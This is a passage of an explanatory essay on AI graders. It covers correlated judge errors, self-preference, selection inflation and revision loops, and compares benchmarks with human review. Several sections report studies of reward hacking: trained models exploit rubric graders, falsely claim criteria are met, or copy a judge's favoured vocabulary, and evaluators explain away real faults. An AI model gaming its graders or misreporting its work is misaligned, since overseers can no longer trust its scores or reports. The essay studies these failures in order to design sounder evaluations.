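Teams often use several graders in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose n judges each have an error with the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of their errors is nσ² from the individual judges plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

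variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges that would be as reliable as the real panel:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five judges and a correlation of r = 0.6 between them, the effective number of judges is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges soon makes little difference, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

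| Judges on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Kohli applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label was the standard. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

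The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges, so a team would probably trust a unanimous verdict much more than it should.

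Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and the majority view of those isn't always the only defensible one. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, they counted as 1.99. People also share errors, but less than the judges do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same kinds of sentence task counted as four to six independent labels.

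### Choosing a different grader

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a grader from another model family. With such a grader, GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't move its own answers up three places. The evidence that this also reduces shared errors is weaker.

In Kohli's main test, the correlation between models' errors was only about 0.05 higher within a family than across families. Each of the three most similar pairs joined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest at 0.60. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download, counted as 3.51 independent judges. Its researchers had predicted stronger correlations within families, but they found a clear difference on only one dataset, where the ten judges counted as 3.36.

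These results seem to conflict with the substantial developer effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, perhaps because the measures differ. Choosing the same wrong option is more specific than getting the same item wrong, and models from one developer may be more alike in which wrong option they choose than in which items they get wrong. Either way, the fact that a grader comes from a different company is poor evidence that it will catch the worker's mistakes. The editor would learn more by giving each candidate grader some faulty drafts from her own worker and seeing which faults it finds.

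A mixed panel weakens the effect of any one judge's preferences. When Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families on the instruction prompts, self-preference fell but didn't disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. Kohli's panel of nine did no better than its best member, and dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. If seven of nine judges misread the thread with three dates, no sensible way of combining their votes will recover the right date.

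The two results are compatible. A panel can cancel one judge's preference, but not a mistake that most of the judges make. A team doesn't know which judge is best until it has compared them with human graders, and a panel gives some protection against picking a bad one. In Kohli's study, five judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine, so there is little reason to pay for more than five.

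Disagreement within a panel can also be useful. In Kohli's test, the panel's majority verdict was right 91% of the time when the vote was unanimous and 63% when it was split. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference fell when they removed the criteria judges disagreed on most. This could backfire for the email company, since the criteria about tone might be removed first. The editor would do better to read the disputed drafts herself.

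The way a team asks the question also matters. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among judges with a large bias. Asking judges for their reasoning is less reliable. It raised the correlation between judges in Kohli's test, and Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others.

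### Rotating the judges

Some judges mark higher than others, and testing on more questions doesn't change that. In the MT-Bench test by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02 out of 10, enough to tie for first in its own ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 5.99, and Qwen came last in the panel's combined ranking.

The CyclicJudge method assigns judges to outputs in rotation. With forty outputs and five judges, each judge grades eight. This costs no more than having one judge grade all forty, if all five judges are priced the same. Suppose the five judges' scores differ from the panel average by +0.8, +0.4, 0, −0.5 and −0.7. A team that used only the last judge would get scores 0.7 below the panel average. When each judge grades an equal share, these differences cancel out in the overall average.

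Zhu and colleagues allowed each method five gradings per question and measured how often its top-ranked model differed from the one the full panel ranked first using all the data. This happened in 51% of repeated samples with a single judge, 33% with a randomly chosen judge for each answer, and 27% with all five judges grading one answer. CyclicJudge had the lowest rate, 20%, because it covered five different answers to each question while using every judge equally.

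Rotating judges brings the score closer to the panel's average but doesn't remove any bias the whole panel shares. A model that grades some of its own answers also keeps part of its advantage. If it gives itself two extra points and grades a fifth of its own answers, its average rises by 0.4 points. The team could exclude each model from grading its own work, but then the models would face slightly different panels.

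The editor has less need to rotate judges when she compares two versions of one skill. If the same judge grades both drafts for each request, its usual harshness lowers both scores and cancels out when she compares them. If she does rotate judges, she should switch them between requests, never between the two drafts for the same request.

### Moving criteria to code

Code has no self-preference bias, which is another reason to use it wherever it can determine the verdict. The judges Pombal and colleagues tested got 81% to 91% of verdicts right on the instruction prompts, while a short script can check for commas without making any of those errors.

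Moving these checks to code leaves the model judge with criteria such as whether a refusal is tactful, and communication was one of the areas where self-preference was strongest on HealthBench. The average bias on the remaining criteria may therefore be higher than on the original rubric, even though the evaluation as a whole is more reliable. A single overall score could hide this, so teams should report the scores from code and from the model separately.

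### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

When a company publishes evaluation results, the choice of judge also matters to people outside the team. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, and said that its own models had made the ratings. Outsiders may use such an index to estimate how close AI development is to running with little human direction.

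The research on self-preference doesn't show whether these ratings are too high or too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers in the test by Yang and colleagues, and Claude Opus 5 favoured its own in the medical one. Both tests were about answer quality, whereas the index is about who led the work. A model could misjudge who led without favouring itself, for example by crediting Claude with a plan that a researcher had suggested in a meeting and never written down.

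Even a small error could matter if the true share is low. Suppose Claude led 2% of the projects and the rater wrongly credited it with leading 5% of the others. The index would then show about 7%, more than three times the true figure. If the error rate stayed the same, the index would still show whether the share was rising. But if the company switched to a newer model as the rater, the index could change even if the research hadn't.

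A model from another company could rate the same projects to check for a bias specific to Claude. But it might make the same mistake about the unwritten plan, because it would read the same records. The researchers who were in the meeting could correct that mistake if they rated a sample of the projects before seeing the model's ratings.

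## Letting the worker revise until the grader is satisfied

When a grader scores a finished draft, its mistakes affect only the score, but if the worker then revises the draft to raise that score, the mistakes can get into the draft as well. Suppose the email company's grader gives extra points to drafts that open by thanking the customer, and nobody has noticed. In a single test, a few drafts get a few points too many. After five rounds of revision, every draft may open that way, even condolence notes, where thanking the customer is inappropriate.

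A loop can use grades in two ways. The worker can revise its output to address the grader's criticisms, or the loop can produce several versions and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods tend to preserve real improvements along with anything the grader overrates.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an account by its employee Rajasekaran of a loop that designed web pages and built whole applications. He separated the worker from the grader because Claude was a poor judge of its own work. When he asked it to evaluate something it had made, it confidently praised the result, even if a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no software test can determine whether the work is good. A separate grader still tended to be lenient towards a model's work, but he found it far easier to make that grader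 sceptical than to make the worker criticise itself.

He wrote four criteria for web pages. Design quality meant that colours, type, layout and images formed a coherent whole. Originality meant deliberate choices instead of templates and familiar AI patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards. Craft covered spacing, contrast and other technical basics, and functionality covered whether people could find and use what they needed. Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so he gave design quality and originality more weight. Both agents had the criteria in their prompts. The evaluator also had sample designs with detailed scores that matched his preferences.

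The generator built a page, and the evaluator opened it in a browser, clicked through it, took screenshots, scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then refined the page or started again in a different style. Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds per page, which took up to four hours. By the ninth round of one run, the generator had produced a polished but unsurprising dark-themed page for a Dutch art museum. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries.

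For applications, he added a planner, which expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The generator built one feature at a time. Before coding each one, it proposed to the evaluator what it would build and how to verify it, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on this "contract". One contract for a game-making program had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator then used the running application as a customer would, and the feature failed if any of four broader scores fell below a threshold. Agreeing on the test beforehand stops either agent from changing the goal later, but it also gives the generator a say in its own test, and only the evaluator's review prevents it from setting easy criteria.

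Rajasekaran compared the full system with a single agent on the game-making program. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable, though it cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison covers only one program, and the full system also had a planner and far more computing, so we can't tell how much the evaluator contributed.

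The defects the evaluator reported are better evidence. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the feature-by-feature contracts and had the evaluator wait until the generator had finished building. He asked for a music production program, which took about four hours and $124. The evaluator praised its appearance but found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the synthesisers and drum machines had no controls. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The generator had tested its work before handing it over but still left these gaps. On simpler tasks, which the newer model could do reliably alone, he found the evaluator an unnecessary expense.

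He reported that in early runs, the evaluator found real faults, explained them away, and approved the work. It also tested superficially. He read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and it took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable to him. Even then, it missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. It also couldn't hear, so it could check that the music program had a mixer but was little help in judging whether the music was good.

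The scores on the web pages generally rose before levelling off, but he regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Phrases he used, such as "the best designs are museum quality", also pushed the pages towards a similar look, which he hadn't foreseen. The first version of a page, before any feedback, was already noticeably better than one made without the criteria, so some of the benefit came from telling the generator what he wanted.

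He wrote the criteria, chose the scored examples, corrected the evaluator when it disagreed with him and decided which results were good. The work shows that a person can bring an evaluator closer to his own judgement by reading a lot of its output, but it offers no evidence about a loop in which nobody does that.

### How much the feedback contributes

A score that rises over several rounds doesn't prove that the grader's comments helped, because the worker has also had more time. Alexander (2026) separated these two effects in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven models each produced small research projects by finding data, analysing it and writing a paper. Each model also graded projects against a 26-item rubric. Every pairing of writer and grader ran three times, for 147 runs, each with two rounds of revision. The average score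 rose from 59% to 76%.

Alexander then had the writers revise the same first versions without any grades or comments and, in a third arrangement, use all their time in one session. The six models other than the writer scored the results, to prevent bias from a run's own grader towards work tailored to its feedback. The projects averaged 73% with feedback, 65% after revision without feedback, and 63% after one long session. Most of the benefit went to the weaker writers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% with feedback, 93% without it and 95% in a single session.

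Revision also made some projects worse. Sixteen of the 147 runs ended with a lower score than they started with. Seventeen of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 21 first versions ran without errors and produced a finished paper, but only 12 of its final versions did. Its average score still rose by 11 points, because most of the rubric covered things other than working code, such as the abstract, prose and references. A project could therefore gain points even if its code stopped working.

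A grader's approval was weak evidence that the work was finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 100% to 6 of the 21 first versions it graded, which left the worker with little to act on, and those runs usually stayed at 100%. Alexander also planted seven faults in a good project, one per copy, and had every model grade each copy. Only replacing the real data with simulated data lowered the score substantially. A worker that revised until those graders found no more problems could have left the other six faults in place.

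### Choosing the highest of several noisy scores

If a loop keeps the version with the highest score, the score will tend to rise even when the work doesn't improve, which is called selection inflation. Suppose the email company's agent writes ten versions of a skill, and all ten deserve exactly 70 out of 100. The grader's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 65 and 75. Any one version has only a 16% chance of scoring above 75, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will. The loop keeps the version with the highest score, even though it is no better than the other nine.

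If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected result is:

expected best score = true quality + e(n) × standard deviation of the error

Here e(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws it is about 1.54, so the expected best score is 70 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 77.7. The apparent gain is nearly eight points, but if the team graded the winning version again, the expected score would be 70.

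| Versions graded | Expected best score, one grading each | Expected best score, average of three gradings each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 5 | 75.8 | 73.4 |
| 10 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| 20 | 79.3 | 75.4 |

The last column assumes that the grader's errors are independent from one reading to the next. Averaging doesn't help with an error that the grader makes every time, such as giving higher scores for thank-yous.

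In practice, some versions really are better than others, so choosing the highest score also brings a real gain. If the true quality of the ten versions also varies, with a standard deviation of 5, the expected best score is about 80.9 and the winner's expected true quality is about 75.4. Half the apparent gain is then real, but no one could tell this from the scores used to pick the winner.

A pass mark has a similar effect. If the company accepts the first draft that scores above 75, a worker that keeps producing drafts worth 70 has a 40% chance of getting one accepted within three attempts and a 97% chance within twenty. Three and twenty are the default and maximum numbers of attempts in Anthropic's Outcomes. The grader's errors probably overlap between attempts, so the real chances would be lower, but extra attempts still give bad work more chances to pass.

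*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes ten rounds of automated changes to the software around a small model, Gemma 4 12B, during which its score rose from 0.330 to 0.386. The researchers collected those scores over several days on different machines. When they measured the first and last versions again on one machine on the same night, most of the gain disappeared. The remaining gains, 0.019 on the development tasks and 0.012 on tasks they had held back, were both small enough to be noise. The change of machines may explain some of the lost gain, and selection may explain some of the rest.

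Revising only the lowest-scoring work also makes revision look more effective than it is. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated academic peer review. Rejected papers were revised in response to a model's reviews, and model reviewers scored them again. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for model-written papers. But some of the rejected papers had probably been unlucky in their first scores, so the average would have risen somewhat even if the papers had been rescored without changes.

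### Better scores for worse answers

Random grading errors inflate the score without harming the work, but consistent ones can make the work worse because the worker learns to produce whatever earns undeserved points. This is clearest in reinforcement learning, where a model adapts to an enormous number of grades during training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions, using a model grader that added up points for the criteria each answer met. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria held out of training. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

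The researchers traced much of the damage to adding up points for separate criteria. Before any training, they edited the model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore raise its reward by replacing the hard part with something easy. When the researchers grouped the criteria so that an answer had to meet a whole group to earn its points, and added conditions that cancelled those points, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the model's score before training.

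Physicians wrote the held-out criteria, but a model applied them, so the result isn't quite a human verdict on the answers. Two models judging without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. The same kind of training did much better on writing tasks, where both judges almost always preferred the trained model. Training against a rubric therefore doesn't always backfire, but nobody could have told the medical case from the writing one by the rubric score alone.

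Some of the undeserved points come from a grader that misapplies the rubric, and some from what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had three stronger models from different companies check GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the trained model had just begun to get credit. On medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the checkers on 83% of medical criteria before training, so a team that tested it only then might have thought it good enough.

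Graders most often erred by accepting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one. A grader in the email loop might pass "gives the deadline and explains how to appeal" for a draft that gives only the deadline. With a stronger grader, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't grow. But judges who saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers, because the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The stronger grader had reduced the grading mistakes but hadn't fixed the gaps in the rubric.

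In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell which of a grader's habits the model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting habits themselves. For example, they added a bonus to the grade whenever an answer praised itself, and tracked the grade with and without the bonus. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4, and training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1. The model learned a planted habit much sooner if the habit often appeared in good answers anyway, because training then rewarded the habit and the quality of the answer together.

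Graders can have this weakness without anyone planting it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. Its average score was 0.83. When a model regraded the answers with instructions to find supporting text for each criterion, the average fell to 0.42.

A skill or prompt changes far less than a model in training, but it can still pick up a grader's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the program silently recorded a 3 every time. Since 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the judge's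 real scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected that version.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also describes a second case, in which a new prompt copied the vocabulary that the judge favoured. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same. These are one engineer's reports from systems in use, with no comparison group, but the mechanism in each is clear.

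Few studies have people rate every round of a revision loop. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes one that did, using essays. One model wrote and graded the essays, and human annotators scored them by the same criteria to test whether the two sets of scores diverged. Wahi cites the work as evidence that a model can exploit a grader without any training.

There is also evidence that such loops can work. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model revised a vaguely written reviewing skill in response to the criteria it had failed. When a different grader scored new reviews, the average rose from 0.58 to 0.74, compared with 0.78 for a skill written by experts. The gain wasn't limited to the first grader or the reviews it had seen. Whether people would have found the reviews better depends on the rubric.

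### Ten reference items and a changing grader

Another approach lets the grader change along with the work. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system that makes the evaluation harder as the agent improves, because a fixed test eventually limits what the agent can learn. But if the worker and the grader both change, a higher score may only mean that the grader has become more lenient, so something has to stay fixed.

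*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a metric from small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of defect. In the email example, one detector might look for a missing deadline and another for a promise the user never made. The system tries different combinations of detectors and favours those that agree with a fixed set of ten reference items. It also uses the consensus among metrics on unlabelled outputs. A second reference set, which the search never reads, serves as an audit. The metric then guides the revision of the agent's skills, and the system alternates between improving the metric and improving the skills.

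The researchers tested this on writing code, querying company databases and writing reports. For comparison, they ran the same skill loop guided by the correct answers or, where none existed, by the best available rubric. Their evolved metric achieved 88% to 110% of that loop's improvement on held-out tasks, which is impressive for so few labels. When they removed the safeguards that tied the metric to its reference items, it became useless for distinguishing good work from bad.

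Ten items are still very few. If each had a pass or fail label, a detector that guessed at random would match all ten about once in 1,024 tries, so a search through thousands of combinations would probably find some that matched by luck. This is selection inflation again, now in the grader, and it makes the unread second set essential.

The reports had no correct answers, so retaining 100% of the improvement on them means only doing as well as an existing rubric. The agent's skills came to exploit flaws in the report metric. An independent judge detected this, and the researchers repaired the metric by adding one detector. A judge that knew the task then preferred the revised reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it picked a winner. That is a good sign, but the judge was a model, and the repair depended on someone having set up an outside check before the gaming began.

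### Explanations for results that may be noise

An analyser can turn a lucky score into a lasting instruction. Suppose the seventh of the ten equally good versions gets the highest score, 78. If the analyser is told this before it reads the versions, it will look for whatever sets the seventh apart, and there will always be some difference, perhaps shorter sentences in its drafts. The analyser then attributes the score to the short sentences, and the reviser adds a rule requiring them, which every later version inherits.

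A team can check for this by asking the analyser to read two versions and predict which one won, and why, before it sees the verdict. If its predictions are no better than guessing, the explanations it gives after seeing the verdict deserve little trust. The team can also make only the change the analyser recommends and rerun the test on new requests.

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, a loop for improving an agent that works on websites accepted three changes to the agent's software over nine rounds, but because of a bug, none of them had ever run. With the bug fixed, the score moved from 0.396 to 0.375, a difference the paper attributes to noise. An analyser that knew only that the score had risen after each change could easily have produced a false explanation of why the changes worked.

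Wahi separates diagnosis from revision for a related reason. A model that does both can invent an explanation to justify a change it was already likely to make. In Wahi's system, one agent reads the failures and may not suggest new wording, and another turns its diagnosis into a small edit. Separating the two doesn't protect against a wrong verdict, because the first agent takes the failures as given. In one case, a corrupted reference label made a correct output look like a failure, and the loop deleted correct compliance rules to match the label.

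Fixes can also fit the test cases too closely. If the email assistant fails on the thread with three conflicting dates, an analyser might recommend "use the last date in the thread". That works for this thread but fails on one where the last message quotes an old deadline. "Use the most recent date that both sides accepted" would be a better rule, but a single example can't show the difference. Melnyk and Dai suggest grouping the failures once there are ten or more, which makes it easier to see what they have in common. With only two or three test prompts, skill-creator produces too few failures to group this way.

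Analysers are more reliable when someone can check their explanations directly. In the first round of a coding test described in *MetaBench-Harness* (2026), the analyser found that 121 of 180 attempts had failed because of their format, for example because the model had wrapped its program in explanatory text. Anyone could confirm this by removing the text and running the program, but there is no similar test for an explanation such as "the tone is too formal".

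### Stopping rules and fresh test items

Most of the benefit of revision seems to come early. In Alexander's experiment, the first revision added 13 points and the second added 5. *GIER* (2025) found that most gains came in the first three rounds and that later changes were negligible or made things worse. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025), quality scores levelled off after about three rounds. A limit of three rounds is a reasonable default for something like an email skill. That limit would have prevented the museum page, so a team looking for an unusual idea may want more rounds, with a person choosing among all the versions at the end.

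The loop should also stop when gains are too small to distinguish from the grader's noise. The editor can measure this noise by having the grader score the same drafts three times. In Alexander's study, 51% of the score changes in the last round were smaller than the grader's noise. The figure was 29% for GPT-6 Sol and 76% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a threshold that suits one grader may be far too low for another.

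The grader's score can keep rising after the work has started to get worse, so a loop that stops only when the score falls may stop too late. In the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak grader's score rose until about the end, but the medical model's performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The loop therefore needs results from test items not used for revision. Wahi's system raises a warning when the pass rate rises on the items used for revision but not on the held-out ones.

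The editor could divide her forty requests into three groups. The agent revises the skill using twenty of them and their grades, and she uses another ten to choose between versions. She keeps the last ten for one final test of the chosen version against the original, with the same grader on the same day. Each draft in a group of ten is worth ten percentage points, so a difference of one draft proves little, and it would help to collect more requests. If the final test goes badly and she sends the skill back for revision, those ten requests have influenced the work, so the next final test needs new requests from recent use.

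She can also include a request that no honest worker can pass, which Wahi calls a canary case. For example, she could ask for a reply that confirms a delivery date, leave the date out of the thread, and put an invented date in the answer key. A good draft would ask for the date and fail the check. If a draft contains the invented date, the worker has found the answer key.

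## What human reviewers find that automated graders miss

Fresh test items can reveal that a worker has learned to get high scores without doing good work, but only if the grader can recognise bad work. If the grader would miss a fault in any draft, another reviewer has to find it. Several research teams have had people review code, research papers and office work that automated graders also judged.

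### Working code that maintainers wouldn't accept

A programmer proposes a change to a shared software project by submitting a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge the change into its code. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 past problems from open-source projects. An agent gets the description of a problem and the project's code as it stood at the time. Its solution passes if it satisfies tests that the agent can't see.

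METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 agent-written solutions, most of which had passed the tests. The agents ran on five models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged. They knew that some of the solutions were written by people, but not which ones.

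The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so a rejection didn't always mean the work was bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

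Some of the rejected solutions had passed the tests without fixing the problem, or had broken other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught many of the functional faults, but tests of this kind don't measure how easy the code is to read and maintain.

The choice of grader can greatly change estimates of a model's ability. METR estimated the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 50 minutes when tests graded the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but the difference is large.

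The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise after a rejection. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the faults, and newer models may do better too. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they might not do in a real project.

In METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that human developers had written for the same changes. METR researchers, who weren't maintainers of the projects, read one attempt at each of 15 tasks. They found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

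| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of the new code | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Passing the tests was good evidence that the main function worked but weak evidence about anything else, although four attempts are too few to be sure. In one of the 15 attempts, the agent wrote a correct function for cutting up text without splitting emoji, but it also rewrote code that the project already had and didn't write adequate tests or documentation. The researchers estimated that the four passing attempts needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the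 tasks from scratch.

### Good code that failed its tests

Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported. The tests or the description had serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82.

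In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict about how the solution was written. One problem asked for more detail in the diagrams that a program draws of code. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't requested. For example, developers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

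The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. This could affect the comparison with maintainers, because METR assumed maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution, but it hadn't chosen those problems at random. If maintainers would have merged some of the failed solutions, the gap between their verdicts and the test results is smaller than 24 points, but their verdicts on the solutions that passed wouldn't change.

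OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

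The graders in all of these coding benchmarks are programs, not models. A test that looks for "get_annotation" requires that name whether or not it matters, while a model that reads the request might accept a different one. The audits therefore don't show how often model graders reject good work. They do show what happens when a grader applies faulty criteria consistently, and a model that has to follow a rubric to the letter has the same problem. Agents also found most of the faults that the engineers found in SWE-bench Pro, so teams can use models to check criteria as well as to apply them.

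### Two research papers and their AI reviewers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to an evaluation loop. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. For each paper, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing time for experiments. The agent could send drafts to a reviewer subagent that saw only the paper and the conference's review form, and it could also use outside AI review services. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

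The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewer subagent never recommended acceptance either, but its usual verdict was a milder "weak reject".

The AI reviewer had noticed most of the faults that the human reviewers found. One agent looked for a way to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. It tried six measurements, none of which worked well enough, and argued that no such method could succeed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The AI reviewer had also objected that six failures didn't prove the general claim. In the other paper, both the human and the AI reviewer complained that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied.

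The authors considered these faults fatal, but the AI reviews listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as similarly important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the study or started again. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside service that had recommended accepting early drafts. Similarly, if the email company's grader listed a missing deadline among remarks about commas, the worker might fix the commas and add only a vague sentence about timing.

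Both papers also exceeded the conference's length limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The agents had instructions about the limit, and a short script could have enforced it.

Two papers are a small sample. The authors knew that an agent had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The AI reviewer's consistent rejections don't show that it would recognise a good paper, because it didn't get one. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. They disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they have released the experts' reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

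### Office work in GDPval

The difference between graders and people looks smaller in OpenAI's GDPval, where the automated grader's agreement with experts (66%) was close to the experts' agreement with one another (71%). But these figures give partial credit for ties. Patwardhan and colleagues recorded a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and then calculated:

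agreement = 1 − |first judge's score − second judge's score|

If an expert prefers the model's report and the grader calls a tie, the agreement is 0.5. A grader could therefore get at least 50% by calling every pair a tie without opening the files. The automated grader scores 16 points above 50%, and a second expert scores 21 points above it.

The average also leaves out the 12 of 220 tasks that the grader couldn't reliably judge. The grader has no internet access, can only run programs written in Python, and struggles with sounds other than speech. Its agreement with experts was lower on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The grader is based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect the lower agreement with self-preference. A company that grades its own best model with the same model could therefore see lower agreement than the average.

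### Model reviewers that did better than people

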